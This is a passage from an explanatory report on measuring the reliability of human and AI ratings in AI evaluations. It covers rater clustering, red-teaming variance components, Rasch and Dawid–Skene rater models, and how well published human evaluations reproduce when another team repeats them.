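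Suppose 20 people give 50 ratings each and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the 1,000 ratings are worth about 170 independent ones. A margin of error that ignores this is too narrow by a factor of about 2.4. The number of people soon matters more than the number of ratings:

| People | Ratings each | Total ratings | Independent ratings they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 170 |
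| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

However many ratings the 20 people give, they can never be worth more than 200 independent ones.

The relevant correlation between a person's ratings depends on how the ratings are used. For one system's average score, the rater's severity adds to the correlation. In a crossed comparison, where each person rates both systems, severity cancels, and the correlation depends on how consistent a person's preference between the systems is from item to item. In the emoji audit, this correlation works out at only about 0.085, but each annotator compared every pair of systems on 290 sentences, so the 870 comparisons of a pair gave only as much information as about 34 independent ones.

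Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of clustering in real datasets with a bootstrap, which imitates repeat evaluations by drawing at random from existing ratings, with replacement. In their comparison between a faithful simulated model and one with 30% of its ratings altered, they drew the ratings in three ways:

- In the first scheme, they drew a set of items and a set of people, and used each person's ratings of all the chosen items. This keeps any habits a person has, but it requires a crossed dataset such as DICES.
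- In the second scheme, they drew people afresh for every item. This treats a person's ratings of different items as unrelated.
- In the third scheme, they drew batches of items, then items and people within each batch. This suits crowdsourcing projects in which one group of people rates one batch.

They used the third scheme on 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They used only the second scheme on D3code, a dataset of 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. The D3code results therefore can't show what difference tracking raters would make.

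The results below use the best split of each budget between items and ratings per item. The comparison used either the most common label for each item or the full distribution of labels.

| Dataset and comparison | Result | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, most common label | p-value with 5,000 ratings | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| DICES, full distribution | p-value with 1,000 ratings | 0.020 | 0.032 |
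| Toxicity, most common label | Ratings needed for p < 0.05 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, full distribution | Ratings needed for p < 0.05 | 500 | 1,000 |

Tracking raters made the same evidence look weaker in every row. In the second row, it also raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100. The effect was larger for a subtler flaw. When only 20% of the ratings were altered, comparing the most common labels in DICES took 25,000 ratings without tracking, and even 50,000 were not enough with it.

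The fivefold increase in the third row is approximate, because the researchers tested only a few budgets, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,500. They also altered ratings at random, regardless of who gave them, so the simulated models didn't appeal to some raters more than others. An evaluation in which raters differ in the models they prefer would probably need still more of them.

None of these corrections is possible without a record of who gave each rating. Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit it.

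### Can the same method work for red teaming?

In red teaming, the sources of variation would include the model under attack, the attacker, the judge and the session. Two interactions would matter most for comparing models. A model×attacker effect arises when attacker skill helps more against one model than another, so two teams can rank the same two models in opposite orders. A model×judge effect arises when a judge makes more mistakes about one model's responses than another's, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model.

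Separating the sources would take several attackers who each attack every model, in random order and over more than one session, and at least two judges who score every conversation. The judging is easy to arrange, because any number of judges can score the same conversations. The attacks are harder, because each attacker produces different conversations and improves with practice.

Differences between attackers can account for a small share of the variance and still make the measured success rate much less precise. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time, and attackers' personal success rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A single attempt's outcome has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Differences between attackers account for 0.03², or 0.0009, which is 1.9% of it. But if 50 people make 600 attempts each, then by the clustering formula those 30,000 attempts give only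 as much precision as about 2,400 independent ones.

No published study appears to have estimated attacker, judge and session effects together for human red teamers. Ganguli and colleagues estimated a baseline for each attacker in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, but they used a single reward model as the judge and did not include a session effect.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) comes close to splitting the variation by source in a related setting. Participants wrote prompts and then marked which features the chatbots' replies contained, and the analysis included an effect for each participant. That effect combines how people wrote their prompts with how they marked the replies, so it corresponds to the attacker and judge effects combined. Having participants mark replies to one another's prompts would help to separate the two.

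*CART* (2026), an automated study, separated the effects of attacker and judge by varying which AI models served in each role while keeping the target the same. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates and the choice of judge for 5.6%. These shares depend on which models the researchers tried in each role, since adding one very weak attacker would raise the attackers' share. Because the experiment used a single target, it also can't show whether the ranking of target models would change with the attacker.

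Judges seem to matter much more in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Three AI judges repeatedly classified 141 responses to hazardous prompts as safe or unsafe, with varied instructions and settings. The item×judge interaction made up 43.9% of the variance, while the wording of the instructions made up less than 5%. The two results are compatible because the judges mostly disagreed about which responses were unsafe and much less about how many were. Such disagreements partly cancel in the overall failure rate that CART analysed.

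Variance shares also depend on the scale used in the analysis. When Messing analysed the same verdicts in log-odds instead of probabilities, the interaction's share rose from 44% to 87%. Readers therefore can't directly compare percentages from different red-teaming studies.

Adding items reduces the error from an item×judge interaction, but not the error from a judge's general leniency, a particular set of instructions, or the annotators' tastes in the emoji audit. In the safety task, Messing found that conventional 95% intervals, which ignore the choice of judge and instructions, contained the true value only 80% of the time, compared with 93% when the analysis included those choices. The method has no term for the interaction between the judge and the model under test, so it can't detect whether a judge is harder on one model than another.

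In their simulations of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues analysed 20,812 responses with separate effects for the type of risk, the source of the instructions and the target model. They used one AI attacker and one AI judge throughout, which suits a study of instructions but means they could not estimate the effects of attacker and judge. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, mentions generalizability theory as a possible addition when auditors can define the full range of acceptable test conditions. For human red teaming, auditors would have to decide whether the relevant population of attackers is ordinary users, paid crowdworkers or skilled criminals.

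## How can scores be corrected for who gave them?

Variance components describe how much raters differ as a group, but not which raters score low or by how much. A rater model estimates each rater's habits together with the quality of the material, so analysts can correct the scores for those habits. The mixed model of attacker ability in Anthropic's 2022 exercise worked on the same principle. Correcting an attack success rate for a judge's mistakes requires human labels as a standard, but most rater models use only the ratings, so they depend more heavily on their assumptions.

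### Estimating severity on a rating scale

The many-facet Rasch model comes from exams in which a candidate's grade shouldn't depend on who marks the essay. A facet is anything that affects a score, such as the candidate, the task or the examiner. For AI outputs, the basic model is

ln[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a score of k rather than k − 1. On the right, θ is the quality of the output and α is the rater's severity. δ is the difficulty of the item, which is usually a scoring criterion, since high marks may be harder to get for accuracy than for coherence. The threshold τₖ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k.

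Suppose θ − δ − τₖ equals 1 for some output. A rater of average severity (α = 0), choosing between the two adjacent scores separated by τₖ, gives the higher one 73% of the time. That falls to 50% for a rater with a severity of 1 and rises to 88% for one with a severity of −1. Software estimates the values that best fit thousands of recorded scores, and analysts then compare the outputs by θ.

The model needs a record of who gave each score, to which output and on which criterion. It assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, that raters work independently, and that each rater is equally severe on every output, criterion and occasion. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, warns that raters who influence one another make the results look more reliable than they are. According to Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help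 page for software that fits these models, the analysis adjusts for severity automatically. If a rater's severity changes between sessions, the model needs an extra term for the session.

### Why raters must overlap

When different raters score different systems, the model can separate rater severity from system quality only if a chain of shared outputs or shared raters connects all the data.

A few shared ratings can be enough to link all the raters. In one of the Council of Europe's examples, four raters score ten candidates. Having every rater score every candidate would take 40 pairings, but 13 are enough to connect the data if all four raters score one candidate and each of the other nine gets one rater. A design with more pairings can still leave the data unconnected if raters 1 and 2 share one set of candidates and raters 3 and 4 share another. In a real exam with 18 raters, one rater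 re-marked two essays from each of the other 17. Without that rater's scores, the panel would have split into three groups with no essays in common.

When only a few shared outputs link the raters, the correction is possible but imprecise. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point, an estimate of the difference in severity between two raters has a standard error of 1.4 points with one shared output and 0.2 with fifty. Correcting for a half-point difference based on one shared output would probably add more error than it removed.

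Correcting for rater severity matters least with the best data, in which every rater scores every system, because severity then cancels out when the systems are compared. Correction can change the ranking only when different raters score different systems, and then there is often little overlap between raters from which to estimate their severity.

### OpenAI's summary ratings, adjusted

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings from OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising with human feedback. Fifteen raters had given 6,312 ratings to news-article summaries from 19 systems, which included human-written summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. The raters scored coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from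 0.31 to 0.50. Many summaries had only one rater.

Raters R04, R10 and R12 were severe, and R02, R06 and R08 were lenient. By average score, the best AI system was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries. A smaller model trained on the same kind of data came second, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After adjustment for rater severity, the human-feedback model came first and a smaller human-feedback model second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them. They note that R10, a severe rater, was among those who scored the new top-ranked model.

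The adjustment for raters can't account for the whole change. When the researchers fitted a Rasch model with no rater term, the human-feedback model had already risen from third to second. That rise came from converting the scores to log-odds.

A more serious problem is that they fitted the many-facet model separately to each system, because they could not estimate a facet for the systems themselves. Severity has no natural zero, so analysts usually set the average severity of the raters in a fit to zero. Suppose systems A and B both have a quality of 0.5, but A's raters have an average severity of 0.5 and B's an average of −0.5. If each fit sets its own raters' average to zero, A's estimated quality becomes 0 and B's becomes 1. The adjustment would remove differences in severity among the raters of each system but leave the difference between the two groups, which distorts the ranking.

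Separate fits need something in common to put them on one scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a shared survey question to align a scale built from AI models' ratings with one built from people's before comparing the two. Without such a link, the new order of the summarisation systems is weak evidence about which was better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their analysis as a proof of concept.

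### Raters who keep to the middle

The reanalysis also measured the spacing of each rater's thresholds to gauge how much of the scale the rater used. The paper is inconsistent about what wide spacing means. Under the standard reading, which Eckes and Jin (2021) give in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, wide spacing indicates a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale.

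A three-point scale shows why. Take an output whose quality, after subtracting difficulty and severity, is 1.5:

| Rater's thresholds | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| −3 and 3 | 1% | 81% | 18% |

The second rater gives the top score only to much better outputs, and the bottom score only to much worse ones. OpenAI's scales may have allowed this habit. The instructions for coherence, for example, described scores of 1, 4 and 7 and left raters to decide when to use the others.

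Correcting for severity doesn't remove a cautious rater's tendency to give good and bad outputs similar scores, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Eckes and Jin therefore used a version of the model that multiplies the thresholds between score categories by a separate number for each rater. In two sets of exam data, severity and this tendency were at most moderately correlated, and allowing for the tendency changed the candidates' ranking.

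### Estimating error tables and true labels together

Labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" need a different model. Dawid and Skene published one in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The model gives each annotator an error table, which lists the chance of each answer for each true label. For example, one annotator's table might show that they flag 95% of harmful responses and 40% of harmless ones, while another's might show that they flag half of the harmful responses and none of the harmless ones.

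If the tables were known, the true label would follow from Bayes' rule:

P(true label t | answers) ∝ P(t) × P(first answer | t) × P(second answer | t) × …

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Since the tables aren't known, the method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for how engaged viewers looked, lists the steps: estimating the most likely labels, using them to work out each annotator's error rates, re-estimating the labels from those rates, and repeating until little changes.

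Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each label the same 2,000 conversations:

| Who called it harmful | Conversations | Majority label | Final chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 450 | Harmful | 98% |
| Cal and one other | 420 | Harmful | 90% |
| Ana and Ben only | 130 | Harmful | 38% |
| Cal only | 130 | Harmless | 62% |
| Ana or Ben alone | 420 | Harmless | 10% |
| Nobody | 450 | Harmless | 2% |

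The first guess is the majority vote, which labels 1,000 conversations harmful. Ana and Ben each flagged 790 of these and Cal flagged 870, so their first estimated accuracies are 79%, 79% and 87%. The accuracies for harmless conversations are the same. Because half of all conversations are harmful, the chance of harm in the 130 conversations that only Ana and Ben flagged depends on two products, 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.13 for "harmful" and 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.87 for "harmless". These give a 68% chance of harm. Further rounds lower Ana's and Ben's estimated accuracy to 70% and raise Cal's to 90%. The products become 0.049 and 0.081, and the chance of harm falls to 38%, so Cal's judgment now outweighs Ana's and Ben's combined.

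The evidence for trusting Cal is that Ana and Ben each agree with Cal on 66% of conversations, but with each other on 58%. If the model's assumptions hold, the final labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the majority vote.

The calculation assumes that each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known. The second assumption means that an item can influence the answers only through its true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. A sarcastic message that misleads every annotator violates this second assumption, because their errors then coincide.

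Votes alone also don't determine which group of conversations is harmful. The numbers above fit equally well if Ana and Ben are right 30% of the time, Cal is right 10% of the time, and every final label is reversed. *BayesPath* (2026), which applies the method to an AI system that reads pathology slides, makes the same point and uses a separate prior estimate to link the tables to the right answers. Starting from the majority vote has a similar effect because it assumes that most annotators are usually right.

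Two annotators provide too little information even with that assumption, because their yes-or-no votes yield three independent proportions and the model has five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two AI classifiers. It started the procedure from 400 human labels and built in an expectation that the classifiers were usually right.

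### Weighting annotators in comparisons

For choices between two answers, analysts can add a reliability parameter to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator s prefers A to B) = σ(βₛ × (r(A) − r(B)))

The correction uses the annotators' choices and a record of who made each one. The rewards r are the same for everyone, and βₛ determines how closely annotator s follows them. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats an annotator with a β of 1 as ideal, one with a β of 0 as choosing at random, and one with a β of −1 as reversing the ranking. When the rewards of two answers differ by 2, these annotators prefer the better answer 88%, 50% and 12% of the time, respectively.

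An older model, Crowd-BT, instead gives each annotator a fixed chance of reporting the opposite of a Bradley–Terry choice. This better describes someone who sometimes presses the wrong button, however obvious the choice. A low β describes someone who misses fine distinctions. With a β of 0.25, an annotator prefers the better answer only 62% of the time when the gap is 2, but 92% of the time when it is 10.

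Multiplying every reward by two and halving every reliability β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so analysts have to fix the scale. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it reverses the ranking. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) prevents this reversal by requiring the reliabilities to add up to one, on the assumption that most annotators label responsibly. Without this requirement, five runs from random starting points gave results consistent with two runs producing one order and three producing its reverse.

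They tested the method on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. Estimating a person's reliability takes many votes, and of the 13,000 internet addresses that voted, only 42 had cast at least 50 votes, so the analysis used 4,321 of the 33,000 votes. Adding reliabilities improved the prediction of votes slightly, raising the chance of ranking a win above a loss from 0.750 to 0.758. Most of the 20 models stayed in roughly the same position. One highlighted change, Vicuna 7B overtaking Koala 13B, also appeared in a version without annotator reliabilities, so it came from a different way of fitting the scores.

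### Is the dissenting annotator wrong?

All three models measure annotators against one another, so they can't distinguish a careless annotator from one who has good reasons for applying a different standard. Suppose Ana and Ben always agree on what is harmful, and Cal disagrees with them 20% of the time. The only tables that fit show no errors by Ana or Ben and count every disagreement as Cal's error. The result is the same whether Cal was distracted, was the only one who had read the guidelines, or has a different view of harm.

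In the Bradley–Terry version, an annotator who chooses at random and one who cares about a quality unrelated to the shared ranking can both have a β near zero. *am-ELO* acknowledges that its parameter mostly measures how well annotators distinguish between models and how consistent they are with other annotators, but still suggests that platforms warn or exclude annotators with low values and pay people in proportion to their scores. This would discourage spam, but it would also pay people to vote with the majority.

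In the mental health study, adjusting for how harshly each psychiatrist scored would erase part of their disagreement over "boundaries". Expert C marked the chatbots down for not explicitly reminding users that they were AI. The adjustment would raise C's low scores to about the panel's average and remove that penalty, though C may have been right that the reminder was needed.

A test-retest check can help distinguish careless raters from those who consistently apply an unusual standard. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) looks for self-consistent raters and treats it as normal for lenient and severe raters to disagree about the same comment.

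Richer models can also represent some differences of taste. Shejole and colleagues describe one that lets each evaluator add or subtract a bonus for items from a particular group, and another that accounts for features such as an item's position on the screen. Analysts have to know which feature matters and record it. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of human feedback, point out that an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others, which a single β can't express. In their view, anyone building such models must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a group's preference or each person's own.

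*PEBS* (2026) takes the last approach. It calibrates a reward model's scores separately for each rater, because an average may not match any actual person. Shrinkage methods like this one pull the estimates for people with few ratings close to the group's average.

### Biases that all raters share

If every rater becomes one unit more lenient, all the estimated qualities rise by one unit. The estimated severities stay the same because they depend only on differences between raters. Similarly, if all raters share a preference for long answers, the estimated quality of long answers rises and the severities don't change.

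Sachdeva and Boudol found such a shared bias by adding a second group of raters. They had nine AI models rate social media comments on a hate speech survey that 11,143 people had already used, then placed the models on the scale derived from the human ratings. All nine marked comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. The AI ratings alone would have shown only that some models did so more readily than others. However, the human scale can't reveal a bias that the human raters share.

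Their study also found that a single severity score per rater is not enough. The models were more likely than expected to flag comments about Muslims and generally less likely to flag comments about gay people. Of 126 combinations of a model and a targeted group, 82 differed significantly from the model's overall tendency. Reversing the order of the survey questions also changed the severity of four models. A single correction per rater would therefore be too large for some comments and too small for others.

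### Are adjusted rankings closer to the truth?

The summarisation reanalysis had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show whether the adjusted order was more accurate than the original. *am-ELO* comes closer to testing this. The researchers corrupted the votes of up to half the annotators and measured how well each method preserved its own original ranking. Accounting for reliability cut the inconsistencies to about 30% of those from the other methods. This is good evidence that the method resists random or reversed votes, but the test treated the original ranking as correct, so it can't detect errors already in that ranking.

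In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, correcting for the judges' severity changed which model ranked first in English. Claude Opus 4.8 led by the simple average, which excluded judges from a model's own family, but GPT-5.5 led after each of two different corrections. Under one correction, the top two scores were 8.27 and 8.24, a tiny gap compared with the 0.95 range in the judges' severity. In Chinese, where that range was 0.61, the leader stayed the same. *CompanionBench* presents the agreement between the corrections as validation, but both assume that a judge is equally severe with every model, so both could be wrong in the same way.

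Correcting for rater severity may leave most of a disagreement in place. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted many-facet models separately to human and AI ratings of the same summaries. The two sets of adjusted quality estimates correlated at only about 0.37, so at least one set must have been a poor measure of whatever quality the other group was rating.

The clearest evidence that correction helps comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which compared scores from 12 AI judges with existing human scores on 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English essays. On the Portuguese essays, the most severe and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although their scores correlated about equally well with the human ones (0.47 to 0.56). In the worst case, calibrating the judges against human scores reduced the share of essays that wrongly failed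 at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. Calibrating with 30 to 100 human-scored essays gave most of the possible improvement.

The calibration corrected the level of the scores much better than their order. It didn't remove each judge's particular disagreements with the human scores, and any changes in the judges' ranking after correcting for severity could be explained by chance. The human scores may also contain errors, since the Portuguese dataset has only one set of scores per essay and doesn't identify who marked it.

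Researchers could run a similar check on human ratings of AI systems, using data in which many people rated every system. They would keep only a few ratings per output, with different raters for different systems, and see whether adjusting for who gave each rating brings the ranking closer to the full panel's. This would show how much the systems' raters must overlap for a correction to work.

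## Do results hold when another team repeats the work, and do tighter protocols help?

Correcting for severity does not remove other differences between teams. The most direct way to learn whether a result depends on the team is to have a second team repeat the evaluation.

### Repeating published evaluations

ReproHum is a project in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, in which partner laboratories repeat published human evaluations. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), whose title lists the main obstacles, concludes that the great majority of human evaluations in NLP were not repeatable, not reproducible or too flawed to justify a repeat.

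The early repeats aimed to match the original in every detail. The organisers later decided this was infeasible and reasoned that a good evaluation should withstand minor differences. Where the original left a step unclear, the laboratories repeating it all used the same agreed solution. In this later phase, Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people rank three explanations of fact-checking verdicts for each of 40 inputs. The scores differed slightly from the original, but the main conclusions held.

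*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight more repeats, covering six experiments from 2021 and 2022. The table shows five of the experiments, with the systems in the same order in both columns of scores.

| What people judged | Original scores | Repeat scores | Pairs of systems in the same order | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
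| Informativeness of summaries (share of times best minus share worst) | 0.26, 0.06, −0.13, −0.18 | 0.25, 0.08, −0.13, −0.19 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Readability of questions for children (1–5) | 4.95, 4.71, 4.08 | 4.38, 3.85, 3.14 | 3 of 3 | 26 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning (0–100) | 90, 87, 86, 85, 85, 70 | 46, 73, 65, 68, 75, 49 | 6 of 15 | 30 |
| Overall quality of summaries (average rank, lower is better) | 1.38, 1.57 | 1.27, 1.33 and 1.49, 1.46 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 | 34 |
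| Definitions in which both annotators found an error (%) | 67, 33, 16 | 54, 51, 57 | 1 of 3 | 59 |

CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples, measures how far the scores moved. For two results, it is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average, with the average measured from the bottom of the scale. On a scale that starts at 1, a fall from 4.71 to 3.85 is a gap of 0.86, and the average is 3.28 above the bottom, which gives 26%. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

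Systems can keep the same ranking even when CV* is medium. All three readability scores fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points but stayed in the same order, as one would expect from a stricter group of annotators. Strictness can't affect the informativeness scores, because annotators had to pick one best and one worst summary each time, so the systems' scores always average zero. This partly explains why the informativeness scores matched closely, but not why each system kept its position.

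Severity can't fully explain the changes in the sentence-rewriting scores. Five of the six systems lost 10 to 21 points, about 17 on average. The system that had ranked first lost 44 and came last, so nearly 30 points of its drop were specific to it.

Strictness doesn't explain the results for definitions of scientific terms either. In the repeat, the two annotators flagged an average of about two-thirds of each system's definitions. In the original, the share ranged from 27% to 77%, so it rose for two systems and fell for the third.

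In the overall-quality experiment, two laboratories followed the same agreed protocol and ranked the two systems in opposite orders. Chance could easily explain this, because the original lead of 0.19 rested on about 32 pairs of summaries, and random variation alone would typically move such a gap by 0.1 to 0.2. But the laboratories may also have carried out the protocol differently. A tied pair gives both systems a rank of 1, so the two systems' average ranks should add up to 3 minus the share of ties. The reported averages therefore imply that the first laboratory's annotators tied 40% of pairs and the other two groups 5%, although the protocol provided for ties only when the summaries were identical. Unless the first laboratory's sample contained far more identical summaries, its annotators probably used ties more freely.

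When repeats give different results, the organisers now have language models rate the same outputs. In earlier tests on five sets of experiments, the models' ratings tended to match one repeat closely and differ from the other. Belz and colleagues suggest that the group of people whose ratings differ from the models' may be a statistical outlier, without implying that they worked carelessly. This inference is weak if the models and the other group share a bias, such as one towards longer text.

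A repeat can fail by chance even when both teams work in the same way. If the original result only just reached significance (p = 0.05) and the true effect is exactly as large as measured, an identical repeat has about an even chance of reaching significance again. To isolate the effect of the team, researchers would need each team to run the evaluation at least twice, then compare the differences between teams with the differences within each team.

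### Groups that agree internally and diverge from one another

Two teams' ratings can diverge because each team works hard to make its own annotators agree. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had six pairs of researchers act as separate research groups. Each pair wrote guidelines for rating chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. All six pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions, such as "the amount of information conveyed by an output" for information content.

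Groups 1 and 2 followed the full procedure. The two members of each group rated 50 replies independently, discussed their differences for up to 30 minutes, and rated the same replies again in a new order. They repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7, then moved on to 50 new replies. Agreement dropped on the new replies, but both groups got back to 0.7 on the second attempt. The other four groups moved to new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7. Lee and colleagues think repetition helped the groups settle their rules, though people who rate the same replies again may also remember what they agreed on.

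The title compares these rules to common law, which differs between countries because each builds on its own precedents. Group 1 judged information content by how specific a reply was, and Group 2 by its length and correctness. When judging humanlikeness, two of the other groups ignored the preceding conversation, so a reply that copied an earlier message could score highly. Another two marked such a reply down. All six groups understood appropriateness in much the same way, as whether the reply made sense in context.

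Lee and colleagues then gave each group's guidelines to crowdworkers, who had first passed a trial by reaching an average kappa above 0.7 with the researchers. These are the crowdworkers' kappas in the main task:

| Guidelines used | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers used Group 1's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both workers used Group 2's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
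| One worker used each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average for Groups 3–6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for Groups 3–6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Using different guidelines lowered agreement most on humanlikeness and hardly at all on appropriateness, which fits the differences in the groups' rules. But even workers with the same guidelines often had low agreement, so strangers may not consistently apply a written rule that two people worked out in discussion. The experiment was small, and all the researchers in the groups were co-authors of the paper.

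Agreement within a team is weak evidence of validity because a team can agree perfectly on a poor rule. Suppose team A scores information content by counting sentences, and team B counts facts the user didn't already know. If one model writes six sentences with one new fact and another writes two sentences with three new facts, team A scores the first model higher and team B scores the second higher, even though the raters within each team agree perfectly (a kappa of 1).

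An earlier study of summaries, cited by Lee and colleagues, found something similar with real annotators. Crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with one another and experts agreed well among themselves, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated.

### What do researchers report?

A second team can use the first team's rules only if the first team published them. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from major NLP conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts written by AI. They recorded which of 20 details about the evaluation each paper reported, including these:

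| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Any demographic information about annotators | 71% |
| Guidelines for annotators | about 50% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |

The median paper reported seven of the 20 details, and only five papers reported more than 13. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16, since some details don't always apply. They counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it, so the figures overstate how thorough the reporting was. Researchers may also have taken steps they didn't mention, so the review is better evidence of what papers report than of what researchers did.

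Missing guidelines are the most serious gap for a team repeating the work, because it has to write its own. The common law experiment suggests that these will differ from the originals. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample a study needs to detect a given effect. Some of their results may therefore be too imprecise for even the original team to repeat reliably.

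Even a paper about reporting can leave readers unsure how closely its coders agreed. For the yes-or-no questions in their coding, Mei and colleagues report 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 in the methods section, but 73% and 0.54 in a paragraph they offer as a model for others.

### Did people carry out the protocol?

Even full guidelines would describe only the planned protocol. Researchers who run randomised trials try to check implementation fidelity, which is how closely people follow the plan. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts on trials that measure how access to an AI model changes people's performance. These trials usually give one randomly chosen group access to the model and compare its performance with that of a control group without access.

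Protocol fidelity can fail even when everyone follows the rules, because the model being tested can change. One expert described a publicly available model that began refusing more requests while the team was preparing its study, although it was nominally the same model. If all participants get an update at the same time, the trial's two groups may remain comparable, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants get the update earlier than others, differences between versions can distort the comparison. A month-long red-teaming exercise has the same problem when the developer updates the target model.

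Participants can also depart from the protocol themselves, as when members of the control group use a chatbot at home. The equivalent in annotation is a person who skips a required step, which can make a good instruction look useless. Suppose the protocol tells annotators to look up every factual claim. Doing so cuts the share of errors they miss from 30% to 10%, but only 40% of annotators do it, and they are no better or worse than the rest at spotting errors. The team as a whole misses

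0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 30% = 22%

An organiser who assumes that everyone complied would conclude that the instruction helps by 8 percentage points, when it helps those who follow it by 20. A record of who searched would reveal the difference. Organisers could log similar evidence for other parts of a protocol:

| What to check | Annotation | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Version of the guidelines, order of the answers | Exact version of the model, its settings and safeguards |
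| People | Who gave each rating, training completed | Who made each attack, experience with AI |
| Steps | Time per item, searches made | Time used, attempts made before each submission |
| Outside influence | Use of AI tools, discussion with other annotators | Attacks that participants shared |
| Occasion | Date, session, repeated items | Date, session, targets already attacked |

The experts suggested several ways to get honest records, including letting participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty. They also suggested removing the data of people who broke the rules, but this can introduce bias because annotators who turn to a forbidden chatbot may be the ones who found the task hardest. Reporting results with and without their data would show how much the choice matters. Logs are also incomplete, since they can show that an annotator opened a web page but not whether the annotator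 read it.

CSET (2025) reports that participants in a workshop on AI testing knew of no best practices for red teaming. It suggests that any exercise testing a model's safeguards also include a version of the model without them. If two teams attacked the same unguarded version, their success rates would also give a rough measure of how the teams differ. This measure would fail if the unguarded model complied with nearly every request, because both teams would then score close to 100%.

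### Do training and detailed guidelines help?

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluation methods, lists several proposals for improving human evaluation: calibrating raters against reference answers, asking for finer-grained judgements, running pilots and registering plans in advance. The studies described here offer only indirect evidence of how much these measures help.

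Mei and colleagues trained their coders for three weeks. The coders practised on ten papers, discussed their mistakes individually with the lead researchers, and then coded five more. They reached 73% agreement with the lead researchers' answers. The coders were used to reading research papers, and many of the questions asked only whether a paper mentioned something, so training people to rate vaguer qualities such as helpfulness would probably produce less agreement.

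Short training and screening seem to do little to improve agreement on such qualities. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health advice still agreed poorly after 90 minutes of preparation, and so did Lee and colleagues' crowdworkers after passing a trial. Such a trial partly selects people whose ratings happened to match the researchers' that day.

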